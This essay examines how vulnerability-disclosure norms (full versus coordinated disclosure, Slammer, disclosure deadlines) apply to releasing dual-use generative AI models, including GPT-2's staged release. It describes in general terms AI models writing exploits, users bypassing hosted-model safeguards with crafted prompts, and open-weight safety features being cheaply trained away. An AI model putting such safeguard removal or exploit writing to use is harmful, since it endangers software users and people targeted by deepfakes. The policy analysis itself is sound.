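# Release norms for dual-use generative code in light of the history of vulnerability disclosure

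## Exploits, patches and generative tools that can be abused

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security flaws in software to the people who can fix them and, at some point, to the public. Researchers who find flaws often write code that exploits them, and for decades they have argued over whether and when to publish that code. These arguments have produced norms, or customary rules, about who hears of a flaw first, how long the finder keeps quiet and how much detail they publish.

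Developers of generative AI face a related decision. Some of their models can find software flaws and write attack code, while others can produce a fake sexual image of a real person or imitate someone's voice. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, Cable and Black, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urged AI developers to start from what software security has already learned. Whether that works depends a good deal on how people find, fix and publish flaws.

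### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software that allows someone to do what the software's owner did not intend. Usually it is a programming mistake, though CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), also counts unsafe settings and design decisions. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of flaws since 1988.)

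Suppose a small company sells a photo viewer called Larkpage. Every picture file begins with a header that gives the picture's size. Larkpage reserves that much memory and copies in the rest of the file, but its programmers forgot to check whether the data fits. Someone can therefore build a file that contains much more data than its header indicates. When Larkpage opens the file, the data runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which may include the address of the instruction the computer will run next.

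Ines, a security researcher, notices that such files crash the program, which is little more than a nuisance. After a week's work, she finds a way to arrange the surplus data so that Larkpage runs instructions she has hidden in the picture. Her file is now an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software to make it do what its owner did not intend. The file only opens the computer's calculator, because she wrote it to show that the flaw is real. Exploit code written for that purpose is called a proof of concept. The term describes why the code was written and gives little indication of how dangerous it is. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, but an attacker who got hold of Ines's file would just have to replace the instructions that open the calculator with harmful ones.

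On day 0 Ines reports the flaw privately to the company and attaches the file. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), five cybersecurity bodies from four countries list a proof of concept among the contents of an ideal report and suggest that the company acknowledge the report within two or three business days. The company confirms that the file does what she claims, ranks the flaw against its other work and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes a particular flaw. Here the patch adds one comparison. If the programmers made the same mistake in the part of Larkpage that opens video, the patch does not fix it there, so the five bodies also advise companies to search for flaws related to any they fix.

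Ines has told the company that she will publish the flaw 90 days after reporting it. She copied this disclosure window, the time a finder keeps a reported flaw private, from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and plans to shorten its own window in 2027. The company releases the patch on day 47. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the details come out on day 90 with or without a patch. In CERT/CC's ideal procedure, the finder and the company agree on a date, exchange drafts of their advisories and publish them on the same day as the patch.

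A patch protects users only after they install it. A photographer installs this one on day 61, and a dental practice that puts off restarting its computers installs it on day 130. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, defines the patch gap as the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user, which is 14 days for the photographer and 83 for the practice. The patch window, which runs from the report to the installation, is 61 days for the photographer and 130 for the practice. During the last 40 of those 130 days, anyone can read Ines's account of the flaw while the practice still runs the old version.

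Attackers may not need Ines's account of the flaw. They can compare the old Larkpage with the new one and work back from the changes to the flaw. With open-source software they can begin even sooner. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that a fix for Chrome is typically visible in the public source code for weeks before it reaches most users, and it counts Chrome's patch gap from when the fix becomes visible. Someone else may also have found the flaw independently while Ines was still waiting for day 90, which researchers call rediscovery.

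The dates here are invented, and real records are less complete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered public records on 3,758 catalogued flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them and a patch for under 16%. They could not date the report to the maker for any of them, and installation dates stay inside each organisation, so nobody can calculate a patch window from these records. One of their data collectors had also logged the publication of exploits as exploitation, an error that accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Publishing an exploit and attacking someone with it are separate events, often carried out by different people, and a published exploit may never be used in an attack.

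### Full and coordinated disclosure

Ines used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, with or without exploit code. Finders usually include the code, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, and some never contact the maker beforehand. CERT/CC also describes limited disclosure, in which the finder warns the public but withholds the proof of concept, and private disclosure, in which the maker tells only its own customers, while some finders tell nobody about the flaw.

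Despite its name, Project Zero's present "Full 90" policy is a form of coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. "Responsible disclosure" is an older term for much the same practice as coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC explains in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it avoids the older term because people disagree about what is responsible. Companies consider it irresponsible to publish a flaw before there is a patch, while finders consider it irresponsible to leave the flaw unpatched.

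### Generative code with two uses

Cable and Black call a security tool dual-use if it can help both defenders and attackers. Dual-use generative code is software of this kind that produces new program code, text, images or sound on request. It includes a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training, which determine what the model produces.

Some of these tools find flaws and write exploits. A much-discussed example is the language model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible mistakes, ran the program to check them, and returned either nothing or a bug report with a proof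 of concept. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then ran separate copies on different files, starting with the highest rated.

In another test, they gave the model flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched, and it turned them into working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to write exploits overnight and had complete ones in the morning.

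Nobody had trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. Other developers train for the skill directly. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders also use such models. Google's Chrome team ran one on its own code and found a flaw that was more than 13 years old.

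An ordinary exploit is narrower in scope than a model that can write exploits. Ines's file works against one mistake in one program, and it stops working on each computer that receives the patch. A model that could have written her file can also be used to attack other programs or to look for a second mistake in the patched Larkpage.

The other group of tools produces material that deceives or degrades people. It includes image models that make sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of a real person, made without consent), speech models that clone a voice, and language models that write fraudulent messages in bulk. *Public Safety*, part of a report by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, lists voice cloning and automated phishing emails among the likely misuses of freely available models. These tools also have ordinary uses. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a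 speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers, would suit someone who makes podcasts.

These tools target a person rather than a flaw in a program. The model works as its developer intended, and no company can remove the weakness by adding one comparison, as Larkpage's maker could. Often the harm is not visible in the output. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that a technical filter may be unable to tell consensual sexual content from non-consensual. A clone of an actor's voice made under contract could be identical to one made by a swindler.

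Cable and Black distinguish harms that the person running a model wants from harms that this person would rather prevent. A hospital, for example, will help to close an accidental security hole in its chatbot. But someone who runs a model to produce attack code or sexual deepfakes wants the harm and will work against whatever protections the developer has built in. Cable and Black expect many of those protections to fail.

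### What a publisher can change after release

Solaiman arranges releases along a gradient with six levels, from a fully closed system to a fully open one, where anyone can download every component. The comparison with exploits depends mainly on how much control the publisher keeps at each level.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What the publisher can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A description of the method, sometimes enough to rebuild the tool | The text, by correction or retraction |
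| Code | Programs that train or run a model, with or without its weights | Later versions, and the publisher's own copy |
| Open weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Later models, but no copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Hosted model | Answers from a model on the provider's computers | Safeguards, usage limits, individual accounts, the model as a whole |
| Access for vetted users | Usually a hosted model, for people the developer has chosen | The same, and the list of users |

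Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The provider of a hosted model can tighten them quickly. This kind of release is called *structured access*, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as release through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Some users get round the safeguards of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts. The provider can then respond, but it cannot recall an exploit or deepfake that a user has already saved, even by closing the user's account.

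People who download a model's open weights can remove its safeguards. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers trained away the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 while preserving its performance. NTIA also judges that developers cannot feasibly reverse a release of weights.

Sometimes a model has few effective safeguards to remove. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the leading models at developing exploits. However, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot can improve the safeguards on its own service, but copies that others have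 downloaded will stay the same unless their owners change them.

Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice shows how little withdrawing a released tool achieves. The company published the speech model on 25 August 2025 and had taken the code down by 5 September, explaining that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Other developers had already backed up the code on 4 September, according to the update log of their own *VibeVoice* (2025). The model platform Hugging Face hosts a converted version, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, with installation instructions. Microsoft could still change its next release. When it published a smaller speech model that December, it changed how it supplies voice prompts, the samples that set how the speech sounds, and gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason. Another user's copy of *VibeVoice* (2025) preserves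 the announcement.

Restricting access to vetted users leaves the developer more options. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing, and Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to chosen security partners. The restriction is much weaker if those users receive the model weights because, as Solaiman notes, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the files on.

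A developer can also combine forms of release over time through a staged release, which makes a model available in steps by size, user group or date. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

### From single flaws to tools

CERT/CC has already met a problem that its own procedure does not fit. It warned that all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard way of adjusting a model's weights, will misclassify inputs doctored to fool them. It was then unclear whom to notify, because the people who devised gradient descent had not put it into anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. CERT/CC concluded that the usual arrangement, in which a product's maker is best placed to fix it, may not suit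 some AI problems.

Disclosure norms are even harder to apply to generative tools that can be abused, because the abuser doesn't want the fix. The dental practice was slow to install its patch but had every reason to want it, whereas a swindler with a voice model has no reason to install a version that refuses to clone voices. Security researchers built their norms for single flaws that somebody can fix. They defend publishing exploits on four grounds: attackers would get the code anyway, publication makes companies fix the flaw, the fix reaches users in time, and defenders gain more than attackers do. Which of these grounds hold for tools that keep producing new outputs?

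## The case for publishing exploit code

People who publish exploit code rarely set out their reasoning as a formal argument. If they did, it would have four premises:

1. Attackers already have the flaw, or will soon find it.
2. Publication makes the software's maker fix it.
3. The fix reaches users in time.
4. Defenders gain more from the code than attackers do.

Therefore, publishing exploit code leaves users safer than withholding it.

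Publishing exploit code gives little away if attackers already know about the flaw, and it does some good if the maker responds with a patch that people install. Those points would equally justify publishing a written description without code. Some defenders of disclosure add a reason specific to code, which is that makers ignore a flaw until they see code that works. Even if the maker releases a patch within a week, hardly anyone may install it, in which case the publisher has mostly informed attackers.

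### From locks to mailing lists

The argument for publishing methods of attack is older than computers. In London during the Great Exhibition of 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked a well-known Chubb lock. He then spent several weeks opening a Bramah lock that had hung for decades in its maker's window, with a prize for anyone who could pick it. Some people complained that discussing lock-picking openly taught burglars how to do it. Charles Tomlinson answered them in the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which he edited from Hobbs's material. He argued that burglars already knew more about picking locks than locksmiths could teach them, and that honest people needed to know which locks were weak. He compared the complaint to the alarm over reports on how London milkmen adulterated their milk, which told customers what the milkmen already knew. Unlike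 software, however, a lock could not be fixed by sending out a patch, so a householder who read the treatise had to buy a better one.

Schneier (2001), a cryptographer who ran the technical side of a security company, recalls that from 1988 CERT collected reports of computer security flaws, passed them to the makers and published nothing until a fix was ready. Makers therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose subscribers posted flaws in full, often with code. Journalists picked up the posts and makers rushed to respond, but attackers also read the list.

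### Culp and Schneier

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed a year of destructive worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, on researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He named five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, and pointed out that researchers had published instructions for every flaw they exploited. The worm writers had used the same techniques, and some had copied file names and exploit code. This is better evidence of a link than timing alone, but it doesn't show whether they could have written the worms without the instructions.

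Culp also disputed the supposed benefits of publishing exploit code. He wrote that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves either, since some of the patches had been available for a year when the worms struck. He argued that software makers would become less open about flaws if openness kept leading to attacks. He wanted people who found a flaw to tell the maker, wait for the patch, and then publish which products the flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to prevent that damage. He conceded that skilled people would still write worms, but said that published code allowed "relative novices" to do it.

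Schneier replied a month later. He asked readers to imagine a graph of the danger from one flaw over time and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit that unskilled people can run. It falls after the maker releases a patch, though never to zero. Culp hoped to limit the danger by restricting who knew the details, whereas Schneier hoped to shorten it by forcing the maker to fix the flaw sooner.

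Schneier thought people who find flaws needed to publish exploit code, because a vendor can deny a vague warning and dismiss a technical description as theoretical. Intel had just dismissed an announcement by the researcher Niels Ferguson that he had broken its video encryption. Ferguson had withheld the details because he feared prosecution. Outsiders also need code to check that a patch removes the flaw.

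In practice, Schneier's and Culp's positions were fairly similar. Schneier also wanted people who found flaws to warn the maker a few weeks before publishing. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control, and agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. They still disagreed about demonstration code, though Schneier admitted that the line between it and an easy-to-use exploit was blurry. L0phtCrack, for example, was a hacker's tool for breaking weak passwords, but its owners sold a later version to network administrators for testing passwords.

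Both men accepted that many users did not install patches, which Schneier attributed to the number of patches and their poor quality. Their main factual disagreement was whether software makers would fix flaws without public pressure. Schneier was sure from experience that they would not, but neither man offered measurements.

### The Slammer worm

Fifteen months after Culp's essay, someone built a worm from a proof of concept published by David Litchfield, who then publicly considered whether he should have released it. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield traces the episode to May 2002, when he was testing a bank's security in Frankfurt. He sent Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, short messages that began with different values to see how it would respond. When a message began with one particular value, the program copied the rest into a fixed amount of memory without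 checking that it would fit, the same mistake Larkpage's programmers made with pictures.

Litchfield wrote an exploit and sent it to Microsoft. The company released a patch in July and agreed that he could discuss the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August. He demonstrated his code there and warned that anyone who didn't install the patch might be helping the next big worm to spread.

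The worm, called Slammer, appeared on 25 January 2003, about six months after the patch. It was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. Each infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the spread from traffic on networks they monitored. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they regard as a minimum, and found that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

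The Slammer worm's traffic overwhelmed networks, even though the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines failed, and emergency services in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. Many network operators were filtering out the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

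Four days later Litchfield (2003) told Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The two programs shared the same memory addresses and the same eight do-nothing instructions in the same place. But his code gave an attacker remote control of one computer, and someone else had written the part that made the worm spread. He estimated that the template had saved "around 20 or so minutes", because whoever wrote the worm plainly knew how to write such exploits.

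Litchfield was judging the harm done by his own publication, so his estimate warrants some caution. Moore and colleagues found two programming mistakes in the part of the worm that picked random addresses, but these do not mean that its author needed help with the exploit.

Litchfield changed his mind several times about publishing exploit code. He first told the Washington Post, "I will probably no longer publish such code." When Smith discussed this statement with him on Bugtraq, he said he was undecided and worried that a future worm might kill people by disabling emergency services (Smith and Litchfield, 2003). A week later, Leyden (2003) reported in *Slammer* that Litchfield would go on publishing.

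His main reason was that a capable attacker could compare the patched program with the old one, find the flaw within minutes and write an exploit without his help. If he published, makers of firewalls and security scanners could update their products sooner. Working code also convinced people when a warning did not. Seven people wrote to him that they had used a proof of concept to get a bigger security budget. Nobody who wrote asked him to stop, but he had raised the question on Bugtraq, where he could expect a sympathetic audience.

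His firm, NGSSoftware, nevertheless began to hold back details for 90 days after each patch. In *Three Cheers for Disclosure*, Cooper (2005), who edited a mailing list on Microsoft security, applauded the delay and wondered who used the details at all. He believed that most security staff waited for someone else to turn the details into a scanner test or a rule for detecting attacks. The delay would not have stopped Slammer, because the patch came out in July and the firm would have published by the end of October, almost three months before the worm.

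By August 2005, Litchfield was considering sharing vulnerability details only with the software's maker and never publishing them, according to eWeek's *Security Firm May Stay Mum* (2005). He said that anyone who had not yet learned about buffer overflows, the kind of mistake behind Slammer, never would.

In 2010, Litchfield guessed that nine in ten SQL Servers had lacked the patch before Slammer and only one in ten afterwards. He based this on impressions from security tests, so the numbers are rough. But if they are anywhere near right, few owners installed the patch even after a conference demonstration and an explicit warning, and most of the rest did so only after the attack. This counts heavily against the premise that the fix reaches users in time. Slammer has little bearing on whether publication makes companies write patches, because Microsoft had finished this one before Litchfield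 showed his code.

Withholding exploit code does not reliably prevent a worm. In March 2004 the company eEye found a flaw in security products made by Internet Security Systems, which released patched versions on 9 March. According to *Reflections on Witty*, eEye published only a high-level description on 18 March, and someone released the Witty worm the following evening. The worm's author either wrote it in less than 48 hours after the announcement or had started earlier, working from the patch or some other source.

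### Swire's model

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Swire (2004) tried to work out when each slogan is right. He sorted cases into four types by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain much |
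|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain much** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives a military base with hidden booby traps as an example of where secrecy works well. Attackers who learn where the traps are can walk around them. Publishing the locations would do little for the defenders, because their commander knows who they are and can give them orders. Secrecy also helps because the attackers may get only one attempt, and a hidden defence works best against a first attack.

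Disclosure helps more when the flaw is in a firewall that thousands of companies use. An attacker can easily buy a copy and probe it as often as they like, so a flaw is unlikely to stay hidden for long. The maker cannot privately warn every customer without some attackers hearing of it, and it cannot make customers install a patch. A public announcement at least reaches customers the maker could not have contacted directly.

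As *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out, Swire rates the effects of disclosure on attackers and defenders only as high or low, so people can accept his model and still classify the same case differently. If Litchfield's template saved Slammer's author only 20 minutes, it helped attackers little and fits Swire's "open source" category. But if such code lets novices build worms, as Culp feared, it belongs under "information sharing", where both sides gain a lot and someone has to weigh one gain against the other.

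Swire also argues that people who favour openness tend to assume that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. He expects at least one of these assumptions to fail in many real cases. The third seems to have failed for most SQL Server owners, who could have had the defence for free six months before they needed it.

Some security specialists rejected the comparison with physical defences. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, told Swire that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. If break-ins go unnoticed, a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that a flaw is still secret, which matters for the premise that attackers already have it.

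### Does publication make companies patch?

Researchers can test Schneier's claim about makers against records. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to study how quickly makers patched flaws and whether disclosure made a difference.

Researchers estimate a hazard, which is the chance that a maker releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so, and compare it before and after a flaw becomes public. A simple average of waiting times would mislead because some flaws become public while the maker is still working on them and others have no patch when the study ends.

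Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw raised a software maker's chance of releasing a patch on a given day by 137%, for example from 1% to about 2.4%. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), describes the effect as a rise of nearly two and a half times. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones, and open-source makers were faster than closed-source ones.

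The raw data seem to count against public disclosure. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code, plotted data from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those known only to the maker. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that makers fixed dangerous flaws first. If so, private reports would look effective simply because they concerned more urgent problems. A statistical model can adjust for a flaw's severity score, but the score will not capture everything the finder and the maker knew.

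Finders also choose when to publish, and their reasons could bias the result in either direction. A finder who publishes because the maker has ignored them for months adds a slow case to the public group. One who publishes because the maker has promised a patch for next week adds a fast case, even though the patch was nearly finished before publication. Separating these effects would require randomly assigning flaws to be published or kept private, which few finders would accept.

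Even a perfect estimate would support only part of the case for publishing exploit code. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publishing information about a flaw, so their result does not show that exploit code adds any further pressure. They also measured when patches were released, and Slammer showed that a patch can be available long before it is widely installed. Finally, by 2001 every large software maker knew that someone who found a flaw might publish it on Bugtraq. The makers in the study may have patched secret flaws faster for that reason, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the practice of disclosure.

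Factors other than publicity also affect how quickly makers patch. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a maker takes also depends on the other makers that share the flaw, including those that sell to different customers. Laws may matter too, since Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found faster patching under legislative pressure. Some makers respond to disclosure by turning to lawyers. In 2005 Sybase threatened to sue Litchfield's firm for publicising information about one of its products, and Cisco tried to suppress a talk about a serious hole in one of its own products.

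The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that makers tend to patch sooner once the public knows about a flaw. Public pressure achieves less when the maker cannot change copies already in use, as with Microsoft's VibeVoice.

### How deadlines became the compromise

If makers respond to the prospect of publicity, threatening to publish may work as well as publishing. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a set of terms that finders could send to a maker with their report. It gave the maker five working days to reply before the finder could go public. A maker that stayed in touch and worked on the problem could expect more time.

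CERT/CC, which had waited for a fix before publishing flaws, moved to the same compromise in the same year. It began to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Schneier welcomed deadlines, provided that finders kept to them, because a vendor that expects endless extensions has little reason to hurry.

He was less happy that CERT told paying subscribers about flaws immediately, and he thought Microsoft's proposed 30-day secrecy period would also create a privileged group of insiders. Litchfield's firm later broke with CERT over its disclosure policy. In eWeek's *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*, CERT's manager replied that the policy was on CERT's website and that the government did not want to provide all of its funding.

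Google founded Project Zero in 2014. Under the team's early rule, a report became public after 90 days or when a patch was broadly available, whichever came first. The security company modzero later adopted the team's terms almost word for word, and its *Disclosure Policy* preserves that rule. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows makers 120 days, but only 15 business days if they cannot be reached.

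Some theory supports deadlines, but it does not single out one number. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who sets the protected period and a software maker who decides when to release the patch. Left to itself, the maker tends to patch later than is best for society because its customers bear much of the losses from an attack. The planner can correct this by shortening the period. How far to shorten it depends on what a faster patch costs the maker and how much damage attackers would do in the meantime, and someone reporting a single flaw can seldom know either.

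A deadline that starts with the report also does not protect people who are slow to install the patch. Under Project Zero's original rule, Ines would have published her account of the Larkpage flaw on day 47, as soon as the patch came out. The photographer would have been exposed for 14 days and the dental practice for 83. Litchfield's firm instead counted its 90 days from the patch's release, which would have had Ines wait until day 137, a week after the dental practice restarted its computers.

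## How the argument was carried over to AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI applied the vocabulary of vulnerability disclosure to GPT-2, although the model had nothing to do with software flaws. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that continued whatever text a user typed in. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this release plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

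OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped that few organisations would do so at first, which would leave time to discuss the risks. In terms of the four premises, it accepted that attackers would get the technology eventually, but not that they would get it at once. Its decision also implied that, for the time being, the full model would help attackers more than defenders.

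### The dispute over GPT-2

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had helped develop the methods behind such models, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. It had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Eighty processors could therefore train GPT-2 in a month, for about $50,000 in rent, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government that wanted to sway a foreign election could easily afford this, but many of the small organisations that might help expose its propaganda could not. Howard still saw some use in a delay and ended up undecided. Security researchers give people time to prepare before they publish a flaw, and he was reluctant to let AI developers do less.

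The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, rejected the comparison with vulnerability disclosure. People who find a software flaw keep it secret so that the maker can fix it, but no maker could fix people's readiness to believe fake news if OpenAI reported it. EFF argued that without a fix to wait for, delay would not reduce the danger, which would grow as powerful institutions built their own models. It also objected that OpenAI had given no date for releasing the rest.

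Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), proposed public awareness as the defence. He argued that people had learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and that they would come to distrust generated text in the same way. This is a version of the premise that publication produces a fix, except that the fix comes from the public rather than the software maker. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for some models, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

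In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while partner organisations studied the larger versions in private.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington were meanwhile working on Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Zellers reasoned that attackers would get such a model anyway and that defenders would gain more from it. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy. Zellers added that Grover's articles were not yet good enough, or easy enough to control, to do much damage. His team published the code and the smaller versions but shared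 the largest only with research teams that applied. More than 30 teams received it, and it was made public some months later.

Soon after OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) reported that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that a great many other people could do the same and that large language models were the best available way to counter generated text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copies.

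The students' copy is good evidence that OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 to itself for long, but weaker evidence that attackers would have had it anyway. The students had free computing from Google, which spammers do not usually get, and they started from code that another team had published. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-size copy. The students also made the next copy easier to build by publishing their reconstruction of the training data. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

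Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. In September his team released a slightly larger model, CTRL, all at once. By then his argument had changed. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, which Shevlane and Dafoe attribute to him, concedes that people could misuse CTRL. It defends the release by comparing it to security research, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. The comparison relies on the premise that defenders gain more than attackers.

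CTRL was also easier to steer, since users could set the style and subject of its text with special keywords. Zellers had thought Grover fairly harmless partly because it lacked such control. As precautions, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (*CTRL*, 2019) asked outside experts to review the release, considered how people might misuse the model, and attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

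OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. In a survey that OpenAI cited, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the final release seemed to add little. OpenAI's partners had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorts possible attackers into three tiers, from people with little skill or money to state-backed groups, and also reports little misuse.

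The lack of observed misuse may mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never much use to attackers. The second explanation fits events in the autumn better, because by then anyone could download the students' copy. But some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat and a competent propagandist would have tried to hide.

The experiment also produced some evidence that, at least for detection, a developer can give defenders much of what they need while withholding the model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had built the detector by training RoBERTa, a different and much smaller model, on samples of GPT-2's output. Outsiders could have done something similar without GPT-2's weights, since OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each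 version in May.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether they held for AI. They proposed estimating separately how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They set aside other benefits, such as scientific progress, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile.

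When considering attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with "counterfactual possession", which means getting the knowledge even if the researcher does not publish it. Attackers may discover it themselves, learn it from one another, or get it from another researcher who publishes first. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility, because otherwise everyone could excuse publishing by expecting someone else to do it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By this standard, the Brown students could not justify releasing their copy by pointing out that other researchers could have made one.

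Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. This depends on whether they notice and understand the publication, how much of what they need it contains, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, when the Grover team used its detector to discard the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

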